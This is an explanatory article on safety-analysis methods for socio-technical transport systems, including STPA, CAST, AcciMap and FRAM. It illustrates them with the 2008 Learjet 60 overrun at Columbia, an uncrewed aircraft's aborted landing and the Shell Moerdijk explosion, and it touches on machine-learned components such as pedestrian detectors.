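# Safety analysis of socio-technical systems that contain machine-learning components, in aviation and transport

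## What does it mean to analyse the safety of a whole system?

Safety analysis means finding out how a machine or an operation could hurt people, ideally before it does, and deciding what would prevent the harm. Engineers in aviation and other transport have done this formally since at least the 1960s, mostly by studying how parts break. A second school, which took shape from the 1990s on, starts from the whole socio-technical system, meaning the machines together with the people, procedures, companies and regulators that design, run, maintain and oversee them. The choice between the two schools has become more pressing as vehicles take on components that are trained on examples rather than programmed line by line, such as a camera system that recognises pedestrians.

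### Counting failures

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing began using it on civil aircraft around 1966. The analyst starts with one unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with AND where all must happen together and with OR where any one is enough.

Suppose the unwanted event is an aeroplane landing without wheel brakes. Two hydraulic supplies feed the brakes through a single valve, so the brakes fail if both supplies fail or if the valve jams. For illustration, assume each supply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, and the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming. Both supplies fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, which is one in a million, and adding the valve makes two in a million. A third supply could at best halve the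 risk, because the valve accounts for the other half. But the multiplication is valid only if the supplies fail independently. If both pipes run through the same wheel well, and a tyre bursting there cuts them both once in 100,000 flights, the total rises to about twelve in a million.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts and the ways each can fail, then traces the effects of each failure. If the valve jams shut, the brakes do not work; if it jams open, the wheels drag. If one pump leaks, the other supply takes over.

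This kind of analysis works for pumps, valves and wiring. Even its best-known critic, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, accepts in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that it suits physical failures in relatively simple systems. It also produces a number to which a regulator can hold a manufacturer, and US airworthiness rules have used failure probabilities since 1970. But it requires a system whose parts can be analysed separately. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions in *STPA Handbook* (2018): the parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine two at a time and then add up.

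### The Learjet 60 at Columbia

On 19 September 2008, a chartered Learjet 60 ran off the end of a runway at Columbia, South Carolina, while the captain was trying to abandon the takeoff. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

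Nobody had checked the tyres for about three weeks. They lost roughly 2 percent of their pressure a day and were by then about 36 percent underinflated. The manual calls for replacing a tyre that has run at 15 percent under. About a second and a half after the first officer called V1, the speed beyond which a crew should normally continue the takeoff, the first tyre broke apart. The captain hesitated, then chose to stop. She raised the levers for the thrust reversers, doors at the back of each engine that turn its thrust forward. The doors opened and the aeroplane slowed.

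Then tyre debris damaged the circuit that carried the signal from the squat switches, the sensors on the landing gear that detect whether the aeroplane's weight is on its wheels. The signal changed from "ground" to "air", and the reverser doors closed. Learjet had designed them to close on almost any anomaly because a reverser that opens in flight can make an aeroplane hard to control. The captain's levers stayed at full reverse, but the engine computers had switched to their forward-thrust settings and converted that lever position into nearly takeoff power. The aeroplane, doing 123 knots with about 2,500 feet of runway left, sped up. No warning came on, and the only cue was that the reverser lights had gone out. The remedy was to push the reverser levers back down, which a pilot trying to stop would be very unlikely to think of doing.

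Thomas (2020) uses this crash as a teaching example in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Primer and Mini-Tutorial*, and writes that the control system "operated exactly as designed". This is correct for the thrust logic but oversimplifies the accident, in which tyres burst and a sensor circuit broke. The NTSB identified the tyre maintenance and the captain's decision to stop after V1 as the probable cause, and listed the reverser design as a contributing factor because it made the crash worse. Investigators could not establish whether the crew would have stopped in time without that design.

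The history of the flaw is more instructive than the slogan. On older Learjets, cables joined the cockpit levers to the reversers, so doors that closed by themselves dragged the lever back and the engine power down with it. No regulation demanded this. It came free with the cable. The Learjet 60 was the first Learjet with fully electronic reverser control, and the protection vanished along with the mechanism that had supplied it. (On the Learjet 45, which had to meet newer certification rules, the electronics imitate the cable: the levers move and the engines drop to idle.)

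Reversers on Learjet 60s had already closed without a command in a rejected takeoff in 1998, and again in 2001 after a landing aeroplane hit deer. Learjet responded by revising the emergency procedure and adding a second ground signal from wheel-speed sensors. The aeroplane at Columbia had this modification, but the second signal counted only after the squat switches had spent at least two minutes in air mode, as they would in a flight, so it had no effect in a rejected takeoff.

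A fault tree could arguably have caught this failure, since a tree that starts from "engines push forward while the crew commands reverse" leads quickly to the squat switches. The NTSB faulted Learjet's safety analysis and the regulator's review of it, and asked for better analyses and better guidance within the existing framework. But an analyst has to think of that starting event first. Learjet's design treated closed reversers as the safe state, as they are in the air. An engineer who then searches for failures that could open the reversers could miss the danger of their closing on the runway.

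The 2012 Moscow accident is a better example of an accident in which nothing broke. According to Leveson and Thomas, a Tupolev landed softly and a little late in a crosswind, too lightly to trip its weight-on-wheels switches, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and quickly called for high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. More switches of the same kind would not have helped, because they would all have given the same reading. Leveson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for losses that arise from interactions among components, and "component failure accident" for the rest. Real accidents often combine the two, as Columbia did.

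### Losses, hazards and control loops

To describe both crashes in the same terms, an analyst needs words that do not assume something broke. A *loss* is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. It need not involve injury. Leveson and Thomas recount how car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because of an anti-theft device that a rental company had fitted to its cars. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry.

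A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions, such as two aircraft too close together. An aeroplane leaving the runway is also a hazard. At Columbia, the worst-case conditions were a steep slope, a five-lane road and an embankment; on a flat field, the crew might only have been frightened. Hazards are separated from losses because designers have some control over whether the aeroplane stays on the runway and very little over what lies beyond it. In this vocabulary, brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

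A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard. Often it is simply the opposite of the hazard. If the hazard is aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart. For the Learjet, a useful constraint would have been that the engines give no more than idle forward thrust when the reversers close without being commanded to. The NTSB noted that US regulations already required a way to ensure roughly this.

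The standard picture of how a constraint is enforced is the *control loop*, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller bases its commands on a process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, while in software it may be only the values of a few variables, as Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. At Columbia, two controllers gave commands that made sense given their process models, but each model was partly wrong. The captain correctly believed that the aeroplane was on the ground but wrongly believed that the reversers were open. The engine computers correctly registered the reversers as closed but wrongly registered the aeroplane as airborne.

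The loop also extends to the company, the manufacturer and the regulator, which an analysis of the aeroplane alone would leave out. Global Exec Aviation's director of maintenance was responsible for tyre pressures but did not know how often they needed checking and kept no record of checks, so that part of the loop had neither a reliable command nor any feedback. The 1998 and 2001 events gave the manufacturer and the regulator feedback about the reverser design. The NTSB concluded that a formal programme for reassessing safety-critical systems in service might have led the regulator to act on that feedback.

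### From Rasmussen to STAMP and resilience

The extension of safety analysis from equipment to organisations and government comes largely from Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. By his own account, his research began with control systems for industrial plants and widened to operators, then managers, then the law, because accident records repeatedly showed causes beyond the equipment. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy with government at the top, followed by regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, while reports and observations pass up. A different academic discipline studied each level, and Rasmussen complained that hardly anyone studied what passed between them.

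Rasmussen also had a theory of why these levels fail to keep a system safe. Pressure to cut costs and the wish to save effort push everyday work towards the boundary of what is safe, without anyone deciding to cross it. His example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in ship design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and harbour design had each made economies that were sensible locally, but none of them could see how these combined. Rasmussen observed that an investigator who looks for a broken rule after such an accident will always find one, because almost nobody follows rules to the letter, and civil servants can strike simply by doing so. The levels later became the rows of AcciMap, his method for mapping an accident's causes.

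Leveson built on this and made it more of an engineering method. Her 2004 paper introduced STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and component failure is only one way for control to be inadequate. Part of her argument was that chains of events explain less than they seem to. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, asked to fly the approach named Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The letter belonged to a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how these events were linked, including a pilot who did not verify the entry, charts and a database that used different identifiers, and the lack of an international standard for such databases. All seven fit the undisputed events, so an investigator who picks one has mostly chosen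 whom to blame. STAMP itself is a set of assumptions about causes. Two working methods are built on it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) examines hazards before they do harm, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) examines accidents that have already happened. STAMP also changes the meaning of "risk", which Leveson now defines by how well the controls enforce the constraints, whereas the older tradition multiplies probability by severity.

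Erik Hollnagel took Rasmussen's remark about rules in another direction. In the resilience view associated with him, people keep systems running by continually adjusting to conditions that the procedures do not cover. These adjustments are why things usually go well, but occasionally several of them reinforce one another and cause an accident. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is based on this idea. On this view, an analyst should study ordinary working days as closely as accidents. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) compares Hollnagel's account with STAMP, including on the role of performance variability. In practice, the two methods differ in emphasis. A STAMP analyst looks first for a constraint that nobody enforced, while a FRAM analyst looks first for variation that is normally harmless.

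### Parts that learn their behaviour

All of these methods were developed for systems of people, machinery and written software. A learned component behaves according to a model fitted to data instead of rules that someone wrote. To make a pedestrian detector, engineers collect many street images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a program that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs largely agree with the marks. They then measure how often the detector is right on images held back from the fitting, without anyone having written a definition of a pedestrian. In a control loop, the detector is usually on the feedback side, as the squat switches were on the Learjet, and its output becomes part of another controller's process model.

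"Correct" means something different for a learned component. The Learjet's reverser logic followed an explicit rule that reverse thrust always required a ground signal. An engineer could read the rule, check the code against it, and count a single exception as a defect. The rule turned out to be wrong for a rejected takeoff, but because it was explicit, an engineer could find the error in it. Leveson holds that in most software-related losses, the program likewise does what its developers intended, but the intention is unsafe. A learned component is specified statistically, by a set of examples and an allowed error rate over a population of cases. If the requirement is to find 99.9 percent of pedestrians, a detector that misses one in a thousand meets it, and one of those misses may be the person now stepping off the kerb. Meeting the requirement therefore does not show that the car is safe,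 even though a single miss does not count as a defect. An engineer also cannot tell from the error rate which pedestrians the detector will miss, or whether the misses will fall at random or all on the same dark stretch of road.

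## How does STPA get from losses to safety requirements?

STPA starts from losses and ends with requirements that a designer or an operator can act on. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the analysis into four steps: define its purpose, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Every step produces requirements, though most of the useful ones come from the last two.

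*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, introduces STPA with an example John Thomas uses to teach the method, before turning to the paper's own flight tests. The example has only two controllers, an uncrewed aircraft's software and the remote operator who supervises it. The aircraft resembles the X-47B, which can take off, fly alongside crewed aircraft and land on a carrier under software control. It is approaching to land and is low on fuel. The software aborts the landing because, while still at altitude, it inferred a strong crosswind from sideslip, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft from one side. It has no measurement of the wind at the landing site. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, expects the aircraft to land, and so does not order it to. Although every part of the aircraft is working, it climbs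 away without enough fuel for another approach.

### Defining the purpose

Stakeholders first name the losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing what each stakeholder values and turning each value into a loss. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed the test programme of a remotely piloted, 1:8.5 scale Airbus A320 model with six electric propellers. The losses they counted were injury to people, damage to the aircraft, failure of the mission and missing test data.

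Next come the hazards. Bowers and Thomas begin their example at the control loops, but the handbook's rules lead to at least two:

- H-1: The aircraft is in the air without enough fuel to complete a landing.
- H-2: The aircraft touches down in a stronger crosswind than it can handle.

Each hazard describes a state of the whole aircraft. Wind sensor failure and brake failure are only possible causes of hazards, and naming causes this early narrows the search. An analyst looking for brake failures may overlook working brakes that never receive a command. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent entirely. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though it precedes most crashes, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas also exclude the word "unsafe" from the list, since the list is supposed to define it, and suggest merging hazards if there are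 more than about seven to ten.

Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, an aircraft must always have enough fuel to land while it is in the air, and it must touch down only in crosswinds it can handle. Other constraints cover what should happen once a hazard exists. If two aircraft have come too close, this must be detected and a collision prevented. The constraint does not call for a collision avoidance system, because choosing a solution at this stage can lead analysts to overlook a better one.

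### Drawing the control structure

The control structure for the example has three boxes arranged by authority, with the operator at the top, the software in the middle and the aircraft at the bottom. The operator can request a landing or force one, and the software can continue the approach or abort it. The aircraft sends sideslip and fuel readings to the software, which sends the fuel state and a landing confirmation to the operator. The operator receives the ground wind report from outside the loop.

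The diagram shows who can influence whom and what information each can receive, so it leaves out radios, satellites and wiring. An arrow means only that a channel exists. A command may still arrive late, or the receiver may ignore it, sometimes for good reason.

This step takes more work than its result suggests. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team began with the engineers' block diagram, and their first version closely resembled it. They mistook a box named "Datalink Management Unit" for a controller until the designers told them it was an Ethernet switch. Another time, everyone on the team insisted that the flaps did not move when the operator commanded a roll. After they consulted the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the command was in the code but commented out, so it never ran. McCafferty and Bumgardner came to regard the shared understanding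 from such arguments as a critical by-product of the step.

The analyst can also use the diagram to work out what feedback the design needs. Leveson and Thomas start with each controller's responsibilities, work out what information it needs to meet them, and then identify what must supply that information. A brake computer responsible for preventing skids has to detect them, so it needs wheel speeds. In the example, the software is responsible for aborting when the crosswind at the landing site is too strong, so it needs a measurement of that crosswind, but it receives only sideslip at altitude. The operator is responsible for overriding the software when its decision would be dangerous, so the operator needs to know what the software is about to decide. The operator instead receives a fuel reading and a landing confirmation that takes no account of the crosswind. The analyst can find both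 gaps before considering any unsafe commands.

### Finding the unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action occurs when a controller gives a command, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong length of time in a context where doing so leads to a hazard. The analyst checks each command in the control structure for all four cases.

| | Software: abort the landing | Operator: force a landing |
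| --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld | The software does not abort when the crosswind at the landing site is too strong [H-2] | The operator does not force a landing when fuel is too low for another approach [H-1] |
| Given | The software aborts when fuel is too low for another approach [H-1] | The operator forces a landing when the crosswind is too strong and there is fuel to wait [H-2] |
| Mistimed | The software aborts only after touching down in too strong a crosswind [H-2] | The operator forces a landing after the aircraft has climbed away and can no longer get back [H-1] |
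| Wrong duration | The software breaks off the abort and descends again while the crosswind is still too strong [H-2] | Does not apply, because the command has no duration |

Two of these entries, the software aborting on low fuel and the operator not forcing a landing, come from Bowers and Thomas, and the others follow the same pattern. Each entry has the five parts the handbook requires: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. The context must be the true state of the world. "The software aborts when it wrongly registers a strong crosswind" would be a mistake at this stage, because the wrong reading is a cause of the unsafe action and belongs in the next step.

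Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The types cover every case because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it does give can be wrong in itself (for example, too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction), in its timing or in its duration. But this covers only the forms a command can take. The analyst still has to think of the contexts, and the handbook offers no proof that none has been missed.

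In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) described the use of STPA up to then as ad hoc and proposed a formal procedure for listing contexts. In his worked example of an automated door controller, the analyst lists the states in which opening the door would be hazardous, and then the states in which not opening it would be.

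For the aborted landing, the same exercise gives four combinations if only two facts matter: whether there is fuel for another approach and whether the crosswind at the landing site is within limits. With plenty of fuel and a light wind, the software can safely land or abort. With plenty of fuel and a strong wind, it must abort. With little fuel and a light wind, as in the example, it must land. But with little fuel and a strong wind, aborting leads to H-1 and landing leads to H-2, so the software has no safe command. The designers have to keep the aircraft out of that state, perhaps by making it start its approach with more fuel, or decide in advance which hazard is worse. Bowers and Thomas list the priority between crosswind and low fuel among the flaws in the design, and attribute it to a bad assumption about permanence, presumably that a crosswind registered once would last.

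STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a backup exists or a good crew would probably recover. McCafferty and Bumgardner relaxed this rule. They identified 73 unsafe control actions from 33 control actions, and dropped any whose context depended on several failures or on another unsafe control action happening first. In one that they dropped, the ground station hands control to the guidance computer without having switched it on. This would require incorrect startup and handover procedures, a crew that skipped its usual communication, and a hands-off operator.

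The rule kept their remedies tied to particular controllers, which is a reasonable aim for a small team with a fixed budget, but it is also risky. Applied strictly to the aborted landing, it could exclude the operator's unsafe control action, because the operator needs to force a landing only when the software wrongly aborts one. The aircraft runs out of fuel only because both controllers act unsafely.

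### Explaining how they could happen

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. To explain an unsafe control action, the analyst looks for four kinds of cause: the controller breaks, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. In the last case, the analyst must also find out why the model is wrong. The feedback may be false, late or missing, or the controller may misinterpret correct feedback.

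In the example, the software's process model contains a crosswind value too high for landing. The designers left out a direct crosswind measurement as redundant because they assumed that sideslip at a certain height roughly equals the crosswind at the landing site. The decision rule makes this worse by aborting immediately instead of continuing the descent to where a later reading might correct the earlier one.

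The operator knows that fuel is low and that the wind on the ground is fine, so they wrongly expect the software to land the aircraft and see no reason to force it. The software does not pass on its estimate of the crosswind or give any warning before it aborts. After the abort, the operator's obvious response is to request the landing again. The software applies the same rule to the same kind of reading and aborts again, which uses more fuel and further delays the override.

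The system can also fail when the operator acts correctly. The operator may try to force a landing, but the radio link delays the command, or the software gives its crosswind rule priority over the operator's order and aborts the landing. An analyst who looked only at unsafe control actions would miss these cases.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", instead of writing out the scenario. In one of their scenarios, the anti-skid system briefly brings the wheel speed signal to zero while the aircraft is still moving after landing, so the automatic brake's software registers the aircraft as already stopped and does not brake. No sensor has failed, so a list of sensor failures would not contain this case. McCafferty and Bumgardner did use lists, with one column for causes and another for feedback failures,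 and found that separating bad decisions from bad information made it easier to think of remedies. Their tables are easier to read than written scenarios, but combinations of causes are harder to see in them.

### Deriving the requirements

The simplest requirements come from inverting the unsafe control actions, as with the hazards, and apply to the controller's behaviour. Others come from the scenarios and mostly concern what the controller has to know. Bowers and Thomas end their analysis with a list of flaws, but the requirements follow fairly directly from it.

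| | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe control action | Aborts the landing when fuel is too low for another approach | Does not force a landing when fuel is too low for another approach |
| Process model behind it | The crosswind is too strong to land | The aircraft is going to land |
| Missing feedback | The crosswind at the landing site | The software's crosswind estimate, and a warning that it is about to abort |
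| Requirement on behaviour | The software must not abort when fuel is too low for another approach | The operator must force a landing when fuel is too low for another approach and the software is about to abort |
| Requirement on feedback | The software must receive a crosswind measurement from the landing site before it decides to abort | The software must show the operator its crosswind estimate and warn of an abort at least a set number of seconds ahead |

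A programmer can build the software's behavioural requirement into the code and test it. But printing the operator's requirement in a manual would achieve little, because an operator who does not know that the software is about to abort cannot follow it. In practice, a requirement on a person usually has to become a requirement on the equipment, training or procedures around that person. The number of seconds cannot be set until someone works out how quickly an operator can react. Leveson and Thomas write such values as "TBD" (to be determined).

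Other flaws on the list lead to further requirements. The landing confirmation must take the crosswind into account. The software must not abort an approach while there is still time to get a better reading at a lower altitude. The operator's procedures must cover what to do after an abort when fuel is low, since asking again will not help. Thomas's tutorial includes training, audits and test cases among the products of STPA. This example suggests a test case in which a simulated approach has high sideslip at altitude, calm air at the landing site and little fuel.

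Every requirement keeps a link back through the scenario and the unsafe control action to the hazard and the loss. If someone later proposes to save money by removing the wind measurement from the landing site because it duplicates the sideslip reading, reviewers can trace the requirement for that measurement to H-1 and the loss of the aircraft.

The quality of the remedies depends heavily on when the analysis happens. McCafferty and Bumgardner's aircraft already had a fixed design, so most of their remedies were procedures and checklist items, such as confirming the flap position before landing, and a few were changes to the displays. Bowers and Thomas met the same problem in their flight tests and recommend applying STPA during design. If the aircraft in the example were already finished, the remedy would probably be an instruction to force a landing when fuel fell below a certain level.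 That might save the aircraft, but the software would still misjudge the wind.

### Managers and regulators as controllers

The four types also apply when the controller is a person or an organisation. Leveson and Thomas apply them to a flight crew who leave a misbehaving brake computer on because their procedures do not tell them to turn it off. Thomas's tutorial includes a control structure for US medicine safety made up entirely of people and organisations. Leveson relates the control loop to ordinary management terms. A controller has responsibilities, its authority is the set of commands it can give, and feedback helps hold it to account.

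The analysis of the aborted landing can therefore continue up the control structure. An engineering manager might approve a design that has no wind measurement at the landing site, when nobody has compared sideslip at altitude with the wind on the ground. The approval is the unsafe control action. In the manager's process model, the measurement is redundant, and the missing feedback is the comparison. The requirement is that the manager must not approve leaving out the measurement until somebody has made the comparison. A regulator's unsafe control actions could include failing to demand a test of low-fuel approaches, approving the aircraft without one, demanding the test only after the aircraft has entered service, or stopping its checks of the results too soon.

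This makes the method socio-technical, because an analyst who reaches the people in the system does not have to switch to a separate theory of human error or company culture. But the method is harder to apply at the upper levels of the system. A manager's influence may consist of priorities, budgets and hints spread over several years, and the contexts that make these unsafe are harder to write down than those for a definite event such as an abort command. Analysts also have to choose to include the upper levels. McCafferty and Bumgardner limited their analysis to the ground station, the ground crew, air traffic control and the airport tower, so it did not include managers or regulators.

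### CAST: working back from an accident

CAST uses the same model to work back from an accident to its causes. The investigator identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that the system violated, documents the control structure as it was at the time, and analyzes it from the physical process upward. For each controller, the investigator records the unsafe control actions that occurred, the circumstances that made them seem reasonable, and the flaws in the controller's process model.

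Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the first step with Comair Flight 5191, whose crew tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The hazard includes operating on the wrong runway or taxiway. The constraint requires the whole safety control structure to prevent this, so the investigation covers more than the two pilots from the start.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows the later steps more fully. Leveson analysed it in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* for a benchmarking exercise led by an EU accident bureau. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and added heat when it was already too hot. Leveson explains that they thought it was warming too slowly, and that nothing in the control room showed how fast the temperature was rising. They expected pressure fluctuations and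 alarms during a restart. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Meanwhile, a protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and trapped the gas that was building up.

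Further up, operations managers had not trained the operators for the restart and had let them write their own work instructions without review by safety engineers. Other Shell plants had had similar incidents with the changed catalyst. The Dutch regulators' yearly checks mainly confirmed that the right written procedures existed, with a few spot checks on whether staff used them.

CAST is easier than STPA in one respect, because the accident has already shown which actions were unsafe. But CAST depends on what the original investigators asked. Leveson concedes that some of the reasons for the management failures at Moerdijk can only be guessed, because the accident report does not give them.

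### What STPA leaves out

STPA deliberately does not estimate likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before a detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They report that teams on real projects have wrongly dismissed reasonable scenarios as marginal or extremely unlikely. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that setting probabilities aside led their team to ask under what circumstances an operator might do something, instead of saying that the operator never would.

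STPA produces a long list of findings but little basis for ranking them. An analyst can put findings linked to the worst losses first, since each finding traces back to a loss, but STPA does not distinguish a misleading sideslip reading that occurs on one approach in ten from one that occurs on one in a million. That difference would matter to anyone choosing between a new wind sensor and a larger fuel reserve. Whether probabilities could settle such choices for software is disputed.

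STPA also comes with no proof that the scenarios are complete. In 2012 Thomas criticised fault trees because an analyst cannot verify that the tree contains every cause and has no rule for when to stop. Both criticisms apply to loss scenarios as the handbook describes them, and several of the handbook's lists of causes end in "etc." STPA does have the advantage of an explicit control structure, which gives the analyst a definite set of loops to examine and gives a reviewer something to check, but the analysis does not cover any loop missing from that structure.

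STPA also does not replace checking the engineering. McCafferty and Bumgardner could use it to recognise that too little power would be a hazard, but not to tell whether their team had chosen the right batteries. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not normally show physical closeness, such as which parts a fire could reach. An STPA analyst studying the Learjet that crashed at Columbia could well have asked what would happen if the squat switches' signal were wrong, but somebody would have had to look at where the wires ran to see that a burst tyre could make it wrong.

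## How do AcciMap and FRAM differ from STPA, and which method finds more?

STPA describes a system by who controls what. An AcciMap shows what caused what in one accident, and a FRAM model shows what each activity in everyday work needs from the others. Three analysts using these methods to study the same airport could report very different findings, so it is hard to say which method finds more.

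### AcciMap

An AcciMap is a single diagram with a horizontal band for each of Rasmussen's levels, from government down to equipment and surroundings. Each contributing factor goes in a box on the band where it arose, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The usual test for an arrow is whether the effect would probably have happened anyway without the cause. The number of bands varies between analysts. Some of the facts about the Learjet crash at Columbia would fall on them like this:

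| Level | Factor | What it led to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | The review of Learjet's safety analysis misses the danger of reversers closing on the runway | The design enters service |
| Manufacturer | The reverser doors close when the ground signal disappears | Damage to one circuit can close them |
| Operating company | The company keeps no record of tyre pressure checks | Nobody notices that the checks have lapsed |
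| Crew | The captain rejects the takeoff after V1 | The aeroplane needs its reversers to stop |
| Equipment and surroundings | An underinflated tyre breaks apart and debris damages the circuit | The ground signal disappears |

Two lines of causes lead to the doors closing. One runs down from the company's record keeping through the tyre to the damaged circuit, and the other runs from the regulator's review through the door logic.

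For each box, the analyst asks whether somebody could have changed it, and addresses a recommendation to whoever could. A shield around the wiring would protect Learjet 60s, while better guidance for the people who review safety analyses might help them catch a similar mistake on a different aircraft. This is why AcciMap users put so much effort into the upper bands. The arrows in those bands are also the hardest to defend, because nobody can rerun the certification with better guidance and see what happens.

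An arrow in an AcciMap can stand for any kind of influence, so the map can include things that nobody commands, such as a tight budget, a hard winter or a piece of rubber hitting a wire. A control diagram tends to leave these out. But an AcciMap covers only what contributed to one accident, and its format doesn't prompt the analyst to look for missing feedback. The missing reports on tyre pressure would be hard to overlook on a control diagram of the same crash.

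### FRAM

To build a FRAM model, the analyst asks people how they actually do a job, breaks the job into functions, and describes each function by six aspects. For example, ground crews at a snowy airport spray departing aircraft with a fluid that keeps ice off the wings for a limited time. In a model of this operation, one function is "take off".

| Aspect | Meaning | For "take off" |
| --- | --- | --- |
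| Input | What starts the function | Clearance from the tower |
| Output | What the function produces | An aircraft in the air |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The wings are free of ice |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | A cleared runway, fuel |
| Control | What guides it | The takeoff procedure |
| Time | When it has to happen | Before the fluid stops working |

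Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. "De-ice the wings" supplies the precondition and starts the timing for the time aspect. "Clear the runway" supplies a resource, and "sequence the traffic" supplies the input.

The analyst then works out how each output varies from day to day, mainly in timing and precision. Suppose the fluid works for 30 minutes and an aircraft normally takes off 18 minutes after spraying. Ground crews who see a queue building start spraying early, snow clearance sometimes overruns, and the tower sometimes lets a few arrivals land first. If each of these adds five minutes, any two still leave two minutes to spare, but all three bring the wait to 33 minutes, and the aircraft reaches the runway unprotected even though everyone has behaved sensibly. The delays are not independent, because heavy snow makes all three more likely.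 It also shortens the life of the fluid. Hollnagel calls this kind of build-up "resonance", a term he borrowed from physics.

In the last step, the analyst looks for ways to monitor or damp the variation. The crews could wait until the tower gives them a takeoff time, or the airport could move the spraying next to the runway. Banning early starts might make things worse, since they may keep the queue short on most days.

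An STPA analyst would quickly identify the unsafe control action, in which the captain takes off after the fluid has stopped working, and the requirement that the captain know when the fluid will stop working. The three delays are harder to find this way because the spraying crew, the snow crew and the tower don't command one another, so a control diagram may contain no arrow between them. The analyst could still record the combination of delays as a loss scenario, but would have to think of it unprompted.

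FRAM has no list of losses to which an analyst can trace each finding, and no lines of authority that show who has to act. It works best when there is existing work to observe, whereas an STPA analyst can start from a design concept. A FRAM analyst would also have had little reason to question the Learjet's reverser logic, because it did the same thing every time.

### The dispute over Safety-II

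FRAM belongs to a wider programme that Hollnagel calls Safety-II. He describes conventional practice, or "Safety-I", as trying to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, mostly by reacting to failures and treating people as a hazard. Under Safety-II, an organisation tries to make as many things as possible go right, and treats people as the resource that makes a system flexible.

Leveson considers Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not seen an industry that works the way Safety-I describes, and that Hollnagel confuses workplace safety with the safety of engineered products. In a 2026 paper, she points out that hospitals don't wait for a crisis before they introduce infection control. She also finds "go right" too vague to use. A chemical plant can meet its production quota while polluting its surroundings, so more things going right doesn't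 necessarily mean that fewer go wrong.

Her most serious objection is to learning from success. A long run without accidents shows only that a system copes with the conditions it has met so far, and it tends to make people overconfident. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources away from better methods. She also associates Safety-II with industries that have many accidents and usually blame their operators.

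Part of the reply comes from Hollnagel, who, as Leveson notes with some exasperation, spends 200 pages criticising Safety-I and then recommends keeping it alongside Safety-II. If so, Safety-II is an addition, and the worry about resources applies only where the two compete for the same budget. Defenders of Safety-II can also argue that because accidents are rare, they make a small sample, and most of the evidence about how people work comes from uneventful days. The blog Surfing Complexity (2024) offers a compromise. It argues that dependence on human adaptation is both dangerous and inevitable, so engineers should design systems that need less of it while organisations study real work to get better at adapting.

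Leveson's complaints about history and vocabulary seem fair, but they apply more to the slogans than to FRAM. An analyst at the snowy airport would study the successful days to see how much of the 30 minutes they used, and would treat a day that used 28 as a warning. That is a decent safeguard against the overconfidence that worries her. She also grants that people "usually vary their performance for very good reasons", and wants systems that stay safe when they do. The remaining disagreement is about how much anyone can know beforehand. In an unpublished paper that the blog quotes, Leveson holds that the design of an engineered system is known and that prediction is usually possible. That view is reasonable for a brake computer but harder to accept for an airport in a snowstorm.

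### Does STPA find more?

The main evidence that STPA finds more comes from comparisons with older, failure-based methods. Studies that include AcciMap or FRAM have often measured something other than how much each method finds.

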